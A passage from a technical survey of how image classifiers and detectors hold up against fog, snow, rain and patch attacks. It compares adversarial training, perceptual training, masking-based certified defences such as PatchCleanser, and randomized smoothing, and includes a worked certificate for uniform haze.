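where β sets the density and ρ is the distance in pixels from the centre of the image. The dataset has no depth information, so d is only a stand-in. It makes the fog thickest in the centre, where the camera operators usually kept the drone.

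The table compares the two detectors on separate test videos. The score is a strict form of mean average precision that also rewards accurate boxes. The second column follows from the formula for the full image width of 1,920 pixels:

| Fog density β | Contrast left at the centre | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.496 |
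| 0.07 | 4.7% | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.8% | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The gain was largest at a density of 0.09, where training on fog raised the score by 0.320. At a density of 0.07, the detector trained on clear images found 38% of the drones and the fog-trained detector found 82%. In clear sky, the fog-trained detector scored about 9% lower and raised slightly more false alarms. RAFT had no such loss when half of its Sintel final frames had snow, but the tasks and the weather differ too much to say why.

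These conditions favour augmentation, because the training and test fog came from the same formula and covered the same ten densities. Levy Birkental and colleagues name the realism of the fog as their main limitation, and they have not tested the detector in real fog.

The collapse in the heaviest fog is probably due to lost contrast rather than a failure of training. With 0.2% of the contrast left, the difference between black and white at the centre shrinks from 255 brightness levels to about half a level, which an ordinary 8-bit image cannot store. The drones the detector still found were probably away from the centre, where this fog is thinner. An attacker who could add fog this dense would not need to optimise it.

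At a density of 0.09, the centre keeps a contrast of about five levels. The optimised pattern in the FogFool attack can change a pixel by almost ten levels, so a pattern of that strength could hide the outline of a drone or imitate one. Training on smooth fog does not expose the detector to such patterns, so its score of 0.408 at this density may be a poor guide to its performance against them.

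## Training against small pixel changes and its limits under fog and snow

Randomly generated fog and snow rarely contain the patterns that an attacker would choose. Adversarial training exposes the model to such patterns, but usually only as small pixel changes. Several teams have tested whether the resulting robustness carries over to fog, snow, rain and drops optimised to fool the model.

### The training objective

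Let f_w be a model with weights w. Standard adversarial training solves

minimise E[ max L(f_w(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] over w

E is the average over the training images x and their correct answers y, and the inner maximum is the small-norm attack from the first section. The trainer approximates this maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent on the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With ten attack steps per image, this method takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

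The same method can also train a model against larger changes, such as simulated weather. The trainer replaces x + δ with G(x, θ), an image covered in simulated weather that is optimised to fool the model. But the trainer has to choose the attack in advance, and the attacker can choose a different one.

### A benchmark with optimised fog and snow

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues measured how well adversarial training against one attack protects against others. They trained 48 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight attacks at several strengths, including two attacks that imitate weather.

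The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method for drawing clouds, which starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the midpoints. Each midpoint is set to the average of its neighbours plus an offset that shrinks as the grid gets finer. The attack optimises the algorithm's parameters instead of choosing them at random. The snow attack covers small, randomly located regions with flakes and optimises their brightness and direction. Optimised flakes were fainter than random ones but caused more errors.

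To compare attacks of different strengths, Kang and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack achieved:

score(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, ε_k) / Σ Best(A, ε_k)

Both sums run over six strengths ε_k. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as models trained on that very attack, not that it is always right. These are the best accuracies:

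| Attack | Weakest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Snow | 84.0% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% |
| L-infinity | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |

Training on optimised fog or snow worked well against the same kind of weather. The test was adaptive because Kang and colleagues reran the attack on each trained model, with full access to the model and 200 steps instead of the ten used in training.

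These accuracies may still somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because each attack aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer would probably cause more errors. The same programs also generated the fog and snow for both training and testing, so the results do not measure how well these models would handle fog generated in another way.

### How much small-norm training carries over

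The benchmark's main result is the mean score over six attacks that small-norm training usually leaves out. These are fog, snow, image warping, changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form, overlaid striped noise, and changes bounded by the L1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes).

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Score under L-infinity attack | Mean score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
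| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, bound 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, bound 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, bound 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, bound 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, bound 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the L-infinity bound from 4 to 32 improved the score under the attack used in training but lowered the mean score on the other six attacks by a quarter. A team that tested only L-infinity attacks would have chosen the wrong model. Lower clean accuracy cannot fully explain the drop in the mean score, because a model trained with an L2 bound of 4,800 recognised only 68.3% of clean images and still had a mean score of 50.5.

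L2 training gave the better results of the two. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a 224 by 224 image, a bound of 2,400 allows every colour value to change by about 6 levels, or 88 values (about 30 pixels) to change by the full 255 levels. The model therefore trains on strong local changes as well as faint ones spread over the whole image.

L2 training substantially improved the scores against snow and the four non-weather attacks, but not against fog. Since fog makes up only a sixth of the mean score, a model can have a good average and still fail against fog.

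Some other training methods helped against both. Kang and colleagues tested these models without any adversarial training:

| Model | Fog score | Snow score | Mean score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50 with noise on small patches | 23.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 trained on about a billion more images | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

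AugMix roughly doubled both weather scores using only random image alterations, but the scores are still low. Based on the table of best accuracies, a fog score of 28.6 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 21% over the six strengths, compared with 12% for the plain ResNet-50 and 75% for models trained on optimised fog.

### Snow in the revised benchmark

A larger team later revised the benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2023). The revised version contains nineteen attacks. Its main measure is average accuracy under eight of them, without the earlier normalisation. The eight include snow but not fog.

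All attacks are again white-box and run separately on each model. These are some of the results on the full ImageNet:

| Model | Clean images | Optimised snow | Mean of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training, bound 8 | 54.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training, bound 4 | 76.1% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
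| ViT-base, L-infinity training, bound 4 | 76.8% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues stress that models can do well on average without training against small pixel changes. DINOv2, a large model that learned mostly from unlabelled images, had the highest average. Under snow, however, two networks trained against small pixel changes did about twice as well as DINOv2. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a modern network without that training, failed almost completely.

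Small-norm training therefore gives partial protection against optimised snow. The best of these models still misclassified seven in ten snowy images, and accuracy on clean images was about ten points lower than for the strongest models without this training. L2 training was no more effective than L-infinity training under snow, so its better average came from other attacks.

The revised benchmark also compared random and optimised versions of the attacks. Performance under the random versions correlated with performance on ImageNet-C, a standard test with ordinary noise, blur and simulated weather. Results for the optimised versions looked more like those for small-norm attacks. A model's score on random snow is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker.

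Robustness to optimised changes does not necessarily help in ordinary weather either. In the traffic-sign experiment by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, training against small pixel changes slightly lowered accuracy in heavy simulated rain.

### Rain and drops against adversarially trained classifiers

Zhai and colleagues optimised rain streaks to fool an ordinary Inception v3, then showed the images to three classifiers defended by ensemble adversarial training. This method trains a classifier on attacks made against several other networks. The rain fooled the three classifiers on 59.2% to 68.2% of the images, while a pixel attack using the same optimisation method fooled them on only 7.0% to 16.3%.

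Liu and colleagues tested their generated raindrops on the same three types of classifier and reported success rates of 52.4% to 63.4%. The comparison with competing pixel attacks is uneven because the black-box raindrop search could try 25 sets of drops on each target, while the pixel attacks had to transfer from Inception v3 without any access to the target.

Both teams also tested an ordinary version of one of the networks, Inception-ResNet v2, which allows a more direct comparison:

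| Attack | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (Zhai and colleagues) | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Rain streaks (Zhai and colleagues) | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| Pixel changes (Liu and colleagues) | 43.3% | 11.7% |
| Raindrops, 25 random draws (Liu and colleagues) | 47.6% | 52.4% |

Adversarial training stopped most of the transferred pixel attacks but none of the rain attacks. The slightly higher success rates for rain and drops may reflect lower accuracy on unaltered images, especially if the rates include images that the classifier already misclassified before the attack.

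It is unclear how much of this failure is due to optimising the rain. Ordinary rain fooled the undefended Inception-ResNet v2 on 41.6% of the images, and Zhai and colleagues do not report how the adversarially trained classifiers did in ordinary rain. The two attacks also differed in size despite their matched optimisation method, because the rain was clearly visible.

These classifiers are also a weak example of adversarial training. The adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 resisted pixel attacks made on another network, but when Liu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to it, a pixel attack with a bound of 16 levels fooled it on 97.5% of the images.

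With the same full access, the search for harmful raindrops succeeded on 89.5% of the images for the defended model and 89.7% for the ordinary version. It succeeded on 88.1% for a ResNet50 with a more demanding form of small-norm training. These figures are more useful because the attacker optimised against the defended model, and they suggest that small-norm training offers almost no protection against generated drops.

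### Why the protection is partial

Weather usually lies far outside the set of changes used in training. If fog of brightness 230 and opacity 0.6 covers a dark pixel of brightness 50, the camera records 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 230 = 158, a change of 108 levels. Training with a bound that large would not work. With a bound of 128, an attacker could turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no model could recognise anything in it. Even at a bound of 32, the best model in the 2019 benchmark was right only 12.9% of the time.

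Small-norm training may even impair recognition in fog. An attacker with a bound of 8 can erase any edge of up to 16 levels by darkening its bright side by 8 levels and brightening its dark side by 8. A model that withstands this attack has to avoid relying on such faint edges. Fog with an opacity of 0.6 shrinks an edge of 40 levels to 16, so the model has learned not to rely on much of the detail that remains. This would explain why L2 training helped against the other attacks but not against fog, although the benchmark does not test the explanation.

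Snow leaves most of the picture's contrast intact between the flakes. The optimiser also made the flakes fainter, which brings them closer to the changes the model trained on. Drops, however, blur strong edges as well as faint ones, so a model that relies on strong edges gains nothing where a drop has smeared them.

### Training on several attacks at once

Training on one attack may not protect against another, but Kang and colleagues found little or no benefit from training on two at once. They combined L-infinity and L2 attacks, using whichever caused the larger loss on each image. This took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding the L1 or warping attack to L-infinity training worked worse than training on the added attack alone.

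A more elaborate method trains a network to generate the noise for several small-norm attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues say it raised average accuracy on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 version from 21.4% to 51.1%. They describe 21.4% as the best result from small-norm training, but elsewhere they list 45.8% for L2 training with what appears to be the same network design. The gain may therefore be closer to five points than thirty. L2 training on a thousand times more images, made by a diffusion model, reached 51.2%.

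Combining small-norm training with PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns, also helped. At a bound of 4, this raised average accuracy on the same benchmark from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy by two points. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% on the benchmark.

None of these experiments used weather in training. Training jointly on optimised fog, snow and small pixel changes would be a more direct test, and the fog and snow programs from the 2019 benchmark already provide the gradients needed for it.

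### Replacing the pixel bound with a perceptual one

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead changed how the bound measures size. They use LPIPS, the feature distance from the attacks on deraining networks. With φ(x) for the features of image x, it is

d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) minimises the worst loss over all images x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is the LPIPS distance from the original image x. It uses LPIPS instead of a pixel norm because equally visible attacks can have very different pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances. A moderate LPIPS bound can therefore include warping and recolouring, which would require a very large L-infinity or L2 bound.

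To check the LPIPS distance measure, the team showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether the two images were the same. Across different attacks, the share of people who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The third column gives the share of images that a model recognised under every one of four attacks: L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring. The fourth column gives the share it recognised when the attacker could make any change within an LPIPS bound.

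| Training | Clean images | All four attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four attacks, one at random per step | 85.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| All four attacks, largest loss | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, distance from the model itself | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, distance from a separate network | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

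Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) did as well as or better than joint training on four attacks, although it trained on none of them and took a quarter of the time. The better version of PAT was over 12 points less accurate on clean images than the best joint training. On ImageNet-100, PAT correctly recognised 32.5% of images under every one of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

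The last column shows that the full perceptual attack still fooled the best model on more than 90% of the images, even though PAT trains on a fast version of that attack. PAT resists several narrower attacks better than the broad one it is designed for.

*R-LPIPS* (2023) also objects that LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker might fool the distance measure along with the classifier. The paper replaces LPIPS with a more robust version and finds PAT models highly vulnerable to attacks within the new bound. However, these attacks may succeed partly because the new bound allows more visible changes than the old one.

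PAT is also designed for changes that people do not notice. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude visible patches from this set, and the same reasoning excludes most fog, snow and drops. They report that PAT handles the random corruptions of ImageNet-C better than small-norm training does, but this is evidence about ordinary disturbances, not attacks.

Tests of PAT have mostly covered the same few attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) lists small-norm changes, recolouring and warping as the attacks used to test both PAT and variation regularisation. The latter method penalises a model for giving different outputs on two attacked versions of the same image.

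The revised benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues is more relevant because it includes optimised snow. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best small-norm training had an average accuracy of 22.6% over the eight attacks, compared with 26.2% for PAT. Adding variation regularisation to PAT raised the average to 29.5%. Snow is only one of the eight attacks, so the seven-point gain could have come entirely from the others.

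## Defences with proofs: masking and random smoothing

A certified defence covers every attack within stated limits, whereas adaptive tests cover only the attacks that the testers tried. The defence's designers define a set of disturbances, such as any change inside one small square, and prove for a given image that no disturbance in the set can make the output wrong. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence, so testers do not need to build an adaptive attack. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the model is right and the proof succeeds.

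The proof holds only for a stated set of image changes, so it helps against mud, drops and fog only if they fall within that set. Masking covers marks confined to a small region. Random smoothing can cover changes to the whole image if a few numbers can describe them.

### Hiding one region at a time

If a mask hides an entire mark, the attacker cannot influence what the model receives. The defender does not know where the mark is, so masking defences cover each part of the image in turn and compare the predictions.

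McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, slide a grey square of 7 by 7 pixels across the image, one pixel at a time, to defend against a patch of 5 by 5. On a CIFAR-10 image this gives 26 × 26 = 676 predictions. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so a block of 3 by 3 neighbouring positions hides the patch completely. (Strictly, this holds only if the patch is at least two pixels from the border or the square can slide past it.)

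Each block of nine predictions then votes for a class if the model's average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the block abstains. If all votes go to one class, the defence outputs that class. If two classes receive votes, it raises an alarm.

The proof requires every block of the clean image to vote for the right class. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, all nine mask positions in at least one block cover it, so that block still votes correctly. If the attacker makes any other block vote for a different class, the defence raises an alarm. With a high threshold, the defence recognised 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images but certified only 43.8%. A low threshold raised the certified share to 77.6% but reduced clean accuracy to 78.8%.

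The defence guarantees that the output is either correct or an alarm. An attacker can therefore keep the alarm on permanently, and could use faint marks to do the same to a soiling detector.

### How PatchCleanser recovers the answer

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a second round of masks to find the right answer without raising an alarm. Its standard setting has 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid. A square patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. For a patch of this size, the paper's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, each covering 8% of the image. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is.

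The defence works as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting answers match the first answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

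The certification condition is that the model gives the right class y on the clean image x under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y, for all m₁ and m₂ in the mask set

Here ⊙ sets the pixels a mask covers to zero. The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes single masks, and there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 different masked images to check.

If the condition holds, none of the three steps can return a wrong answer. In step 1, the model answers correctly under the mask that hides the patch, so an answer shared by all masks must be right. In step 2, one of the second masks hides the patch and the model answers correctly under it, so a wrong minority answer cannot pass. Step 3 could return a wrong answer only if the majority were wrong. In that case, the model's correct answer under the mask that hides the patch would have been in the minority. Its answers after adding each second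 mask would also have been correct, so step 2 would already have returned the correct answer.

With a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, PatchCleanser recognised 83.9% of clean ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Certified accuracy depended strongly on the size, shape and number of patches:

| What the attacker may alter | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
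|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any one rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from only 500 images. In the same test, 63.2% of images were certified against one square patch covering 2% of the image. Splitting that area into two patches lowered the share by more than 17 percentage points.

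The defence takes about 672 milliseconds per image in this setting. A faster version with fewer, larger masks takes 79 milliseconds but certifies only 44.3%. A camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some of the frames, or running the masked predictions in parallel on several processors.

### Masks over traffic signs, and other recent work

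A mask that hides the patch may also hide the part that identifies the object. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to the German traffic signs in GTSRB, with a square patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinarily trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. For the smaller of the two networks, the error rate was about 3% with masks at the border but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask covers the digits.

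Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while defended accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. However, their baseline was unusually weak because it omitted the original PatchCleanser step of training on images with random squares cut out. Some of the 55-point gain might therefore come from any training that hides parts of the image.

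They also optimised actual patches against the undefended ResNet-50, and the defended version recognised 85.7% of the attacked signs. The attack was not adapted to the defence, so accuracy against the best possible patch could lie between 60.0% and about 85.7%. Each network was trained only once, and all the patches were digital.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace PatchCleanser's second round of masking with a count of the predictions from one round. They arrange the masks so that six of them hide each possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser.

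This claim needs checking, because the paper's theorems concern how many masks cover each patch position and do not establish that the count picks the right class. If an attacker designed a patch that left a seventh masked image correctly classified and turned all the others to one wrong class, the right class would appear seven times instead of six, and the wrong majority would win. The method may not save time either. For a patch 32 pixels wide and the paper's 48-pixel masks, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666.

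These certificates are also limited to labelled test images, whereas a car on the road has neither the right answer nor a clean version of the frame. The car could check whether all masked predictions agree with the model's own answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the predictions never all agree with it on a successfully attacked version of a certified image, because the model gives the wrong answer when the patch is visible and the right one when a mask hides it.

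MRCert uses combinations of up to four masks to tell an untouched image from one with a single patch, and it can certify either. Zhou and colleagues report that it certifies 35.1% of attacked ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, while an improved successor of PatchCleanser certifies none. The extra masks require much more computation, because a set of 36 masks allows 66,711 different combinations of one to four.

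### Twenty spots on a six-by-six grid

A dirty lens usually has more than one spot. Xiang and colleagues explain how to extend their method to K patches by replacing the single masks with every possible combination of K masks. The proof then requires correct answers under every pair of combinations.

The cost is easiest to see on an idealised grid of 6 by 6 cells, where each mask hides exactly one cell and each spot fits inside one cell. One spot needs 36 masks. If K spots lie in K different cells, the number of combinations is 36! / (K! (36 − K)!):

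| Spots | Combinations of masks | Share of the image hidden by one combination | Largest share hidden by a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 630 | 6% | 11% |
| 8 | 30,260,340 | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 7,307,872,110 | 56% | 100% |

At one millisecond per prediction, the first round for twenty spots would take 85 days per image. Faster computers would not make the proof work, because from 18 spots upwards, two combinations of cells can together hide all 36. The model would then have to classify a blank picture, so the condition could hold only for the class it assigns to blank pictures.

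Real masks each hide more of the image than the idealised ones because they have to overlap. For the smaller AdvRain drops, which are 20 pixels wide, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks 54 pixels wide. Each hides 5.8% of the image, about twice the area of a grid cell. One large mask could cover all the drops if they were close together, but the attacker decides where they go and can spread them out.

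### Faint marks, small signs and fog

Translucent marks fit the assumptions of masking well because the proof allows any content inside the patch, including a faint stain or a blurred drop. Making the mark harder to see therefore does not help the attack. However, the mask must cover the whole mark, including edges too faint for people to notice. If the eight blotches of the Translucent Patch lay far apart, they would count as eight patches, which means about 30 million combinations of mask positions on the idealised grid.

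The small size of signs in a camera frame is a further difficulty. The certified results above are for classifiers whose images mostly show one main object, whereas a car first has to find a sign in a much larger picture. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square covering 2% of the image is about 204 pixels wide, while a distant sign may be only 40 pixels wide. A spot that is small relative to the lens can therefore cover the entire sign, and any mask that hides the spot will also hide the sign.

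Natural dirt also makes the guarantee harder to obtain. The proof starts from the image as it would be without the attacker's patch. If ordinary rain has already wetted the lens, the model has to be right on the rainy image under every pair of masks, which is harder than being right on the clean photographs in these experiments.

Fog over the whole image lies outside the set altogether, since only a mask over the entire picture would hide it.

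### Smoothing over the amount of weather

Random smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with a random change added on top of the attacker's, and returns the most frequent answer. If the right answer wins by a wide enough margin, a limited change by the attacker cannot alter the result.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used random noise on every pixel to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with an L2 norm below 127/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, such a change could shift each pixel by about a third of one brightness level. A stain that shifts colour values by 60 levels could cover only about one pixel, so the guarantee excludes almost any visible fog or dirt.

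Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, randomise the parameters of a transformation instead of the pixels. To defend against changes in brightness, for example, they classify copies with random changes in brightness. The approach works directly for transformations they call resolvable, which means that applying the transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with another parameter:

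G(G(x, s), t) = G(x, u), where u depends only on s and t

The randomly altered copies of an attacked image are then copies of the clean image with a different distribution of parameters. Li and colleagues calculate how much this shift can change the vote. In the simplest case, the parameters add (u = s + t). Blurring a whole image with a Gaussian filter has this property if s is the squared radius of the blur.

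### An illustration with uniform haze

Uniform haze has the property too. The following calculation illustrates the method and is not a result from Li and colleagues. Let A be the colour of the haze and s its optical depth, a measure of its thickness. The hazy image is

G(x, s) = e^(−s) x + (1 − e^(−s)) A

This is the blend from the first section with an opacity of 1 − e^(−s). Adding a second layer of depth t gives

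e^(−t) [e^(−s) x + (1 − e^(−s)) A] + (1 − e^(−t)) A = e^(−(s+t)) x + (1 − e^(−(s+t))) A

so the depths add.

The defender now adds a random depth T to every image, drawn from an exponential distribution with density r e^(−rt). The average extra depth is 1/r. Let w(t) be 1 if the model is wrong at total depth t and 0 if it is right. If the model is right on a share p of the random copies of the clean image, its error rate is

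1 − p = ∫ r e^(−rt) w(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

An attacker who adds haze of depth s shifts the total depth to s + T. The error rate becomes

∫ r e^(−r(t−s)) w(t) dt = e^(rs) ∫ r e^(−rt) w(t) dt, for t from s to infinity

The integral on the right is at most 1 − p, because it leaves out the depths below s. The attacker can therefore multiply the error rate by at most e^(rs). The right class keeps its majority as long as e^(rs)(1 − p) is below one half, which gives

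s < −ln(2(1 − p)) / r

With p = 0.95 and r = 5, the limit is 0.46. Haze of this depth has an opacity of 37% and can raise the error rate from 5% to at most 50%. Other settings give these limits:

| Rate r | Average extra depth | Share of right answers p | Largest safe depth | Opacity at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 54% |
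| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 68% |

Heavier random haze allows a larger limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. If the average extra depth rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the share of right answers falls from 95% to 80%, the defender gains nothing. Training on hazy images could raise that share, so weather augmentation and certification can work together.

### The cost in accuracy and time

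Li and colleagues certified several changes to whole ImageNet images, using 500 test images. The undefended classifier recognised 74.4% of them without an attack:

| Change to the image | Certified accuracy with smoothing | Undefended accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blur with a squared radius of up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness, up to ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
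| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together, in smaller ranges | 32.8% | 4.0% |

Smoothing over brightness lowered accuracy on clean images by only about two points, to 72.2%, but smoothing over blur lowered it by 15 points, to 59.2%. The amount of random blur had to suit the attack. With an average squared radius of 5, no image passed the test. An average of 10 gave the 51.6% in the table, and an average of 20 gave 48.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 53.2%.

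The third row of the table is relevant to fog. Li and colleagues write a combined change as (1 + c)x + b, where c is the change in contrast and b the shift in brightness. Uniform grey haze with an opacity of 40% has c = −0.4 and b = 0.4A, where A is the brightness of the haze and is at most 1 on their scale. Such haze lies within the stated ranges, so the 61.4% figure should apply to it too, although Li and colleagues do not say so. A certificate for haze alone might do better, because it would not have to cover brighter and darker pictures that no haze could produce.

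Certification took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor, with 100,000 random copies for changes like those in the table. Engineers can certify test images in advance, but on the road the car would still have to classify many random copies of each frame to take the vote. The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly. Li and colleagues estimate a lower limit for p from the copies, with a 0.1% chance of error.

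### Patterned fog, distance and drops

The haze certificate fails when the opacity varies across the image, as it does in FogFool's patterned fog. Adding a uniform layer makes this fog denser but leaves it patterned. The result does not match the clean image under uniform haze of any depth, so the calculation above no longer applies.

A defender could instead add an independent random depth to each pixel. The attacker's multiplier would become e^(r(s₁ + s₂ + …)), with one term per pixel, so the limit of 0.46 would apply to the sum of all the depths. This would allow 37% haze on a single pixel, or a depth of 0.000009 on each of 50,176 pixels. If the fog could only combine 16 fixed patterns in varying amounts, the limit would be 0.029 per pattern when all are equally strong, or about 3% opacity. The defender can certify only weaker fog when the attacker has more ways to vary it.

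In real fog, the optical depth at a pixel is βd, where β is the density of the fog and d is the distance to the object the pixel shows. At a density of 0.01 per metre, a sign 20 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 37%. If the defender knows d for every pixel, the densities add just as the depths did, and the same formula gives a safe limit for β. But the car would need to get the distances from a source that neither the fog nor the attacker can disturb. The defender must also know the colour of the fog, because two layers of different colours do not combine into one layer of either colour.

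Drops blur small regions at positions the attacker chooses, so a certificate for blurring the whole image does not cover them. Li and colleagues have a second method for transformations such as rotation, where applying two in a row does not exactly match applying a single one. They apply the transformation at many closely spaced parameter values and certify each resulting image against small L2 changes. If every other permitted value gives an image close enough to one of these, the whole range is certified.

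This worked for a single angle of rotation, but certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and clean accuracy fell to 46.2%. Twenty drops have forty coordinates, so trying only ten values for each would require 10⁴⁰ images, and ten positions across the picture would probably be too coarse.

Smoothing may still help a little with weather that it does not certify. Li and colleagues smoothed a model over blur, shift, brightness and contrast, then tested it on the ordinary disturbances of ImageNet-C at their highest severity. It recognised 21.9% of the images, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary model and 25.7% for one trained with AugMix. These figures are averages over all types of damage, not only weather.

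*General Lipschitz* (2023) later offered a numerical procedure for deriving such certificates, including for combinations of transformations. It is also limited to resolvable transformations. It could therefore make a certificate for uniform haze combined with a change in brightness easier to calculate, but it does not solve the problem of patterned fog or scattered drops.
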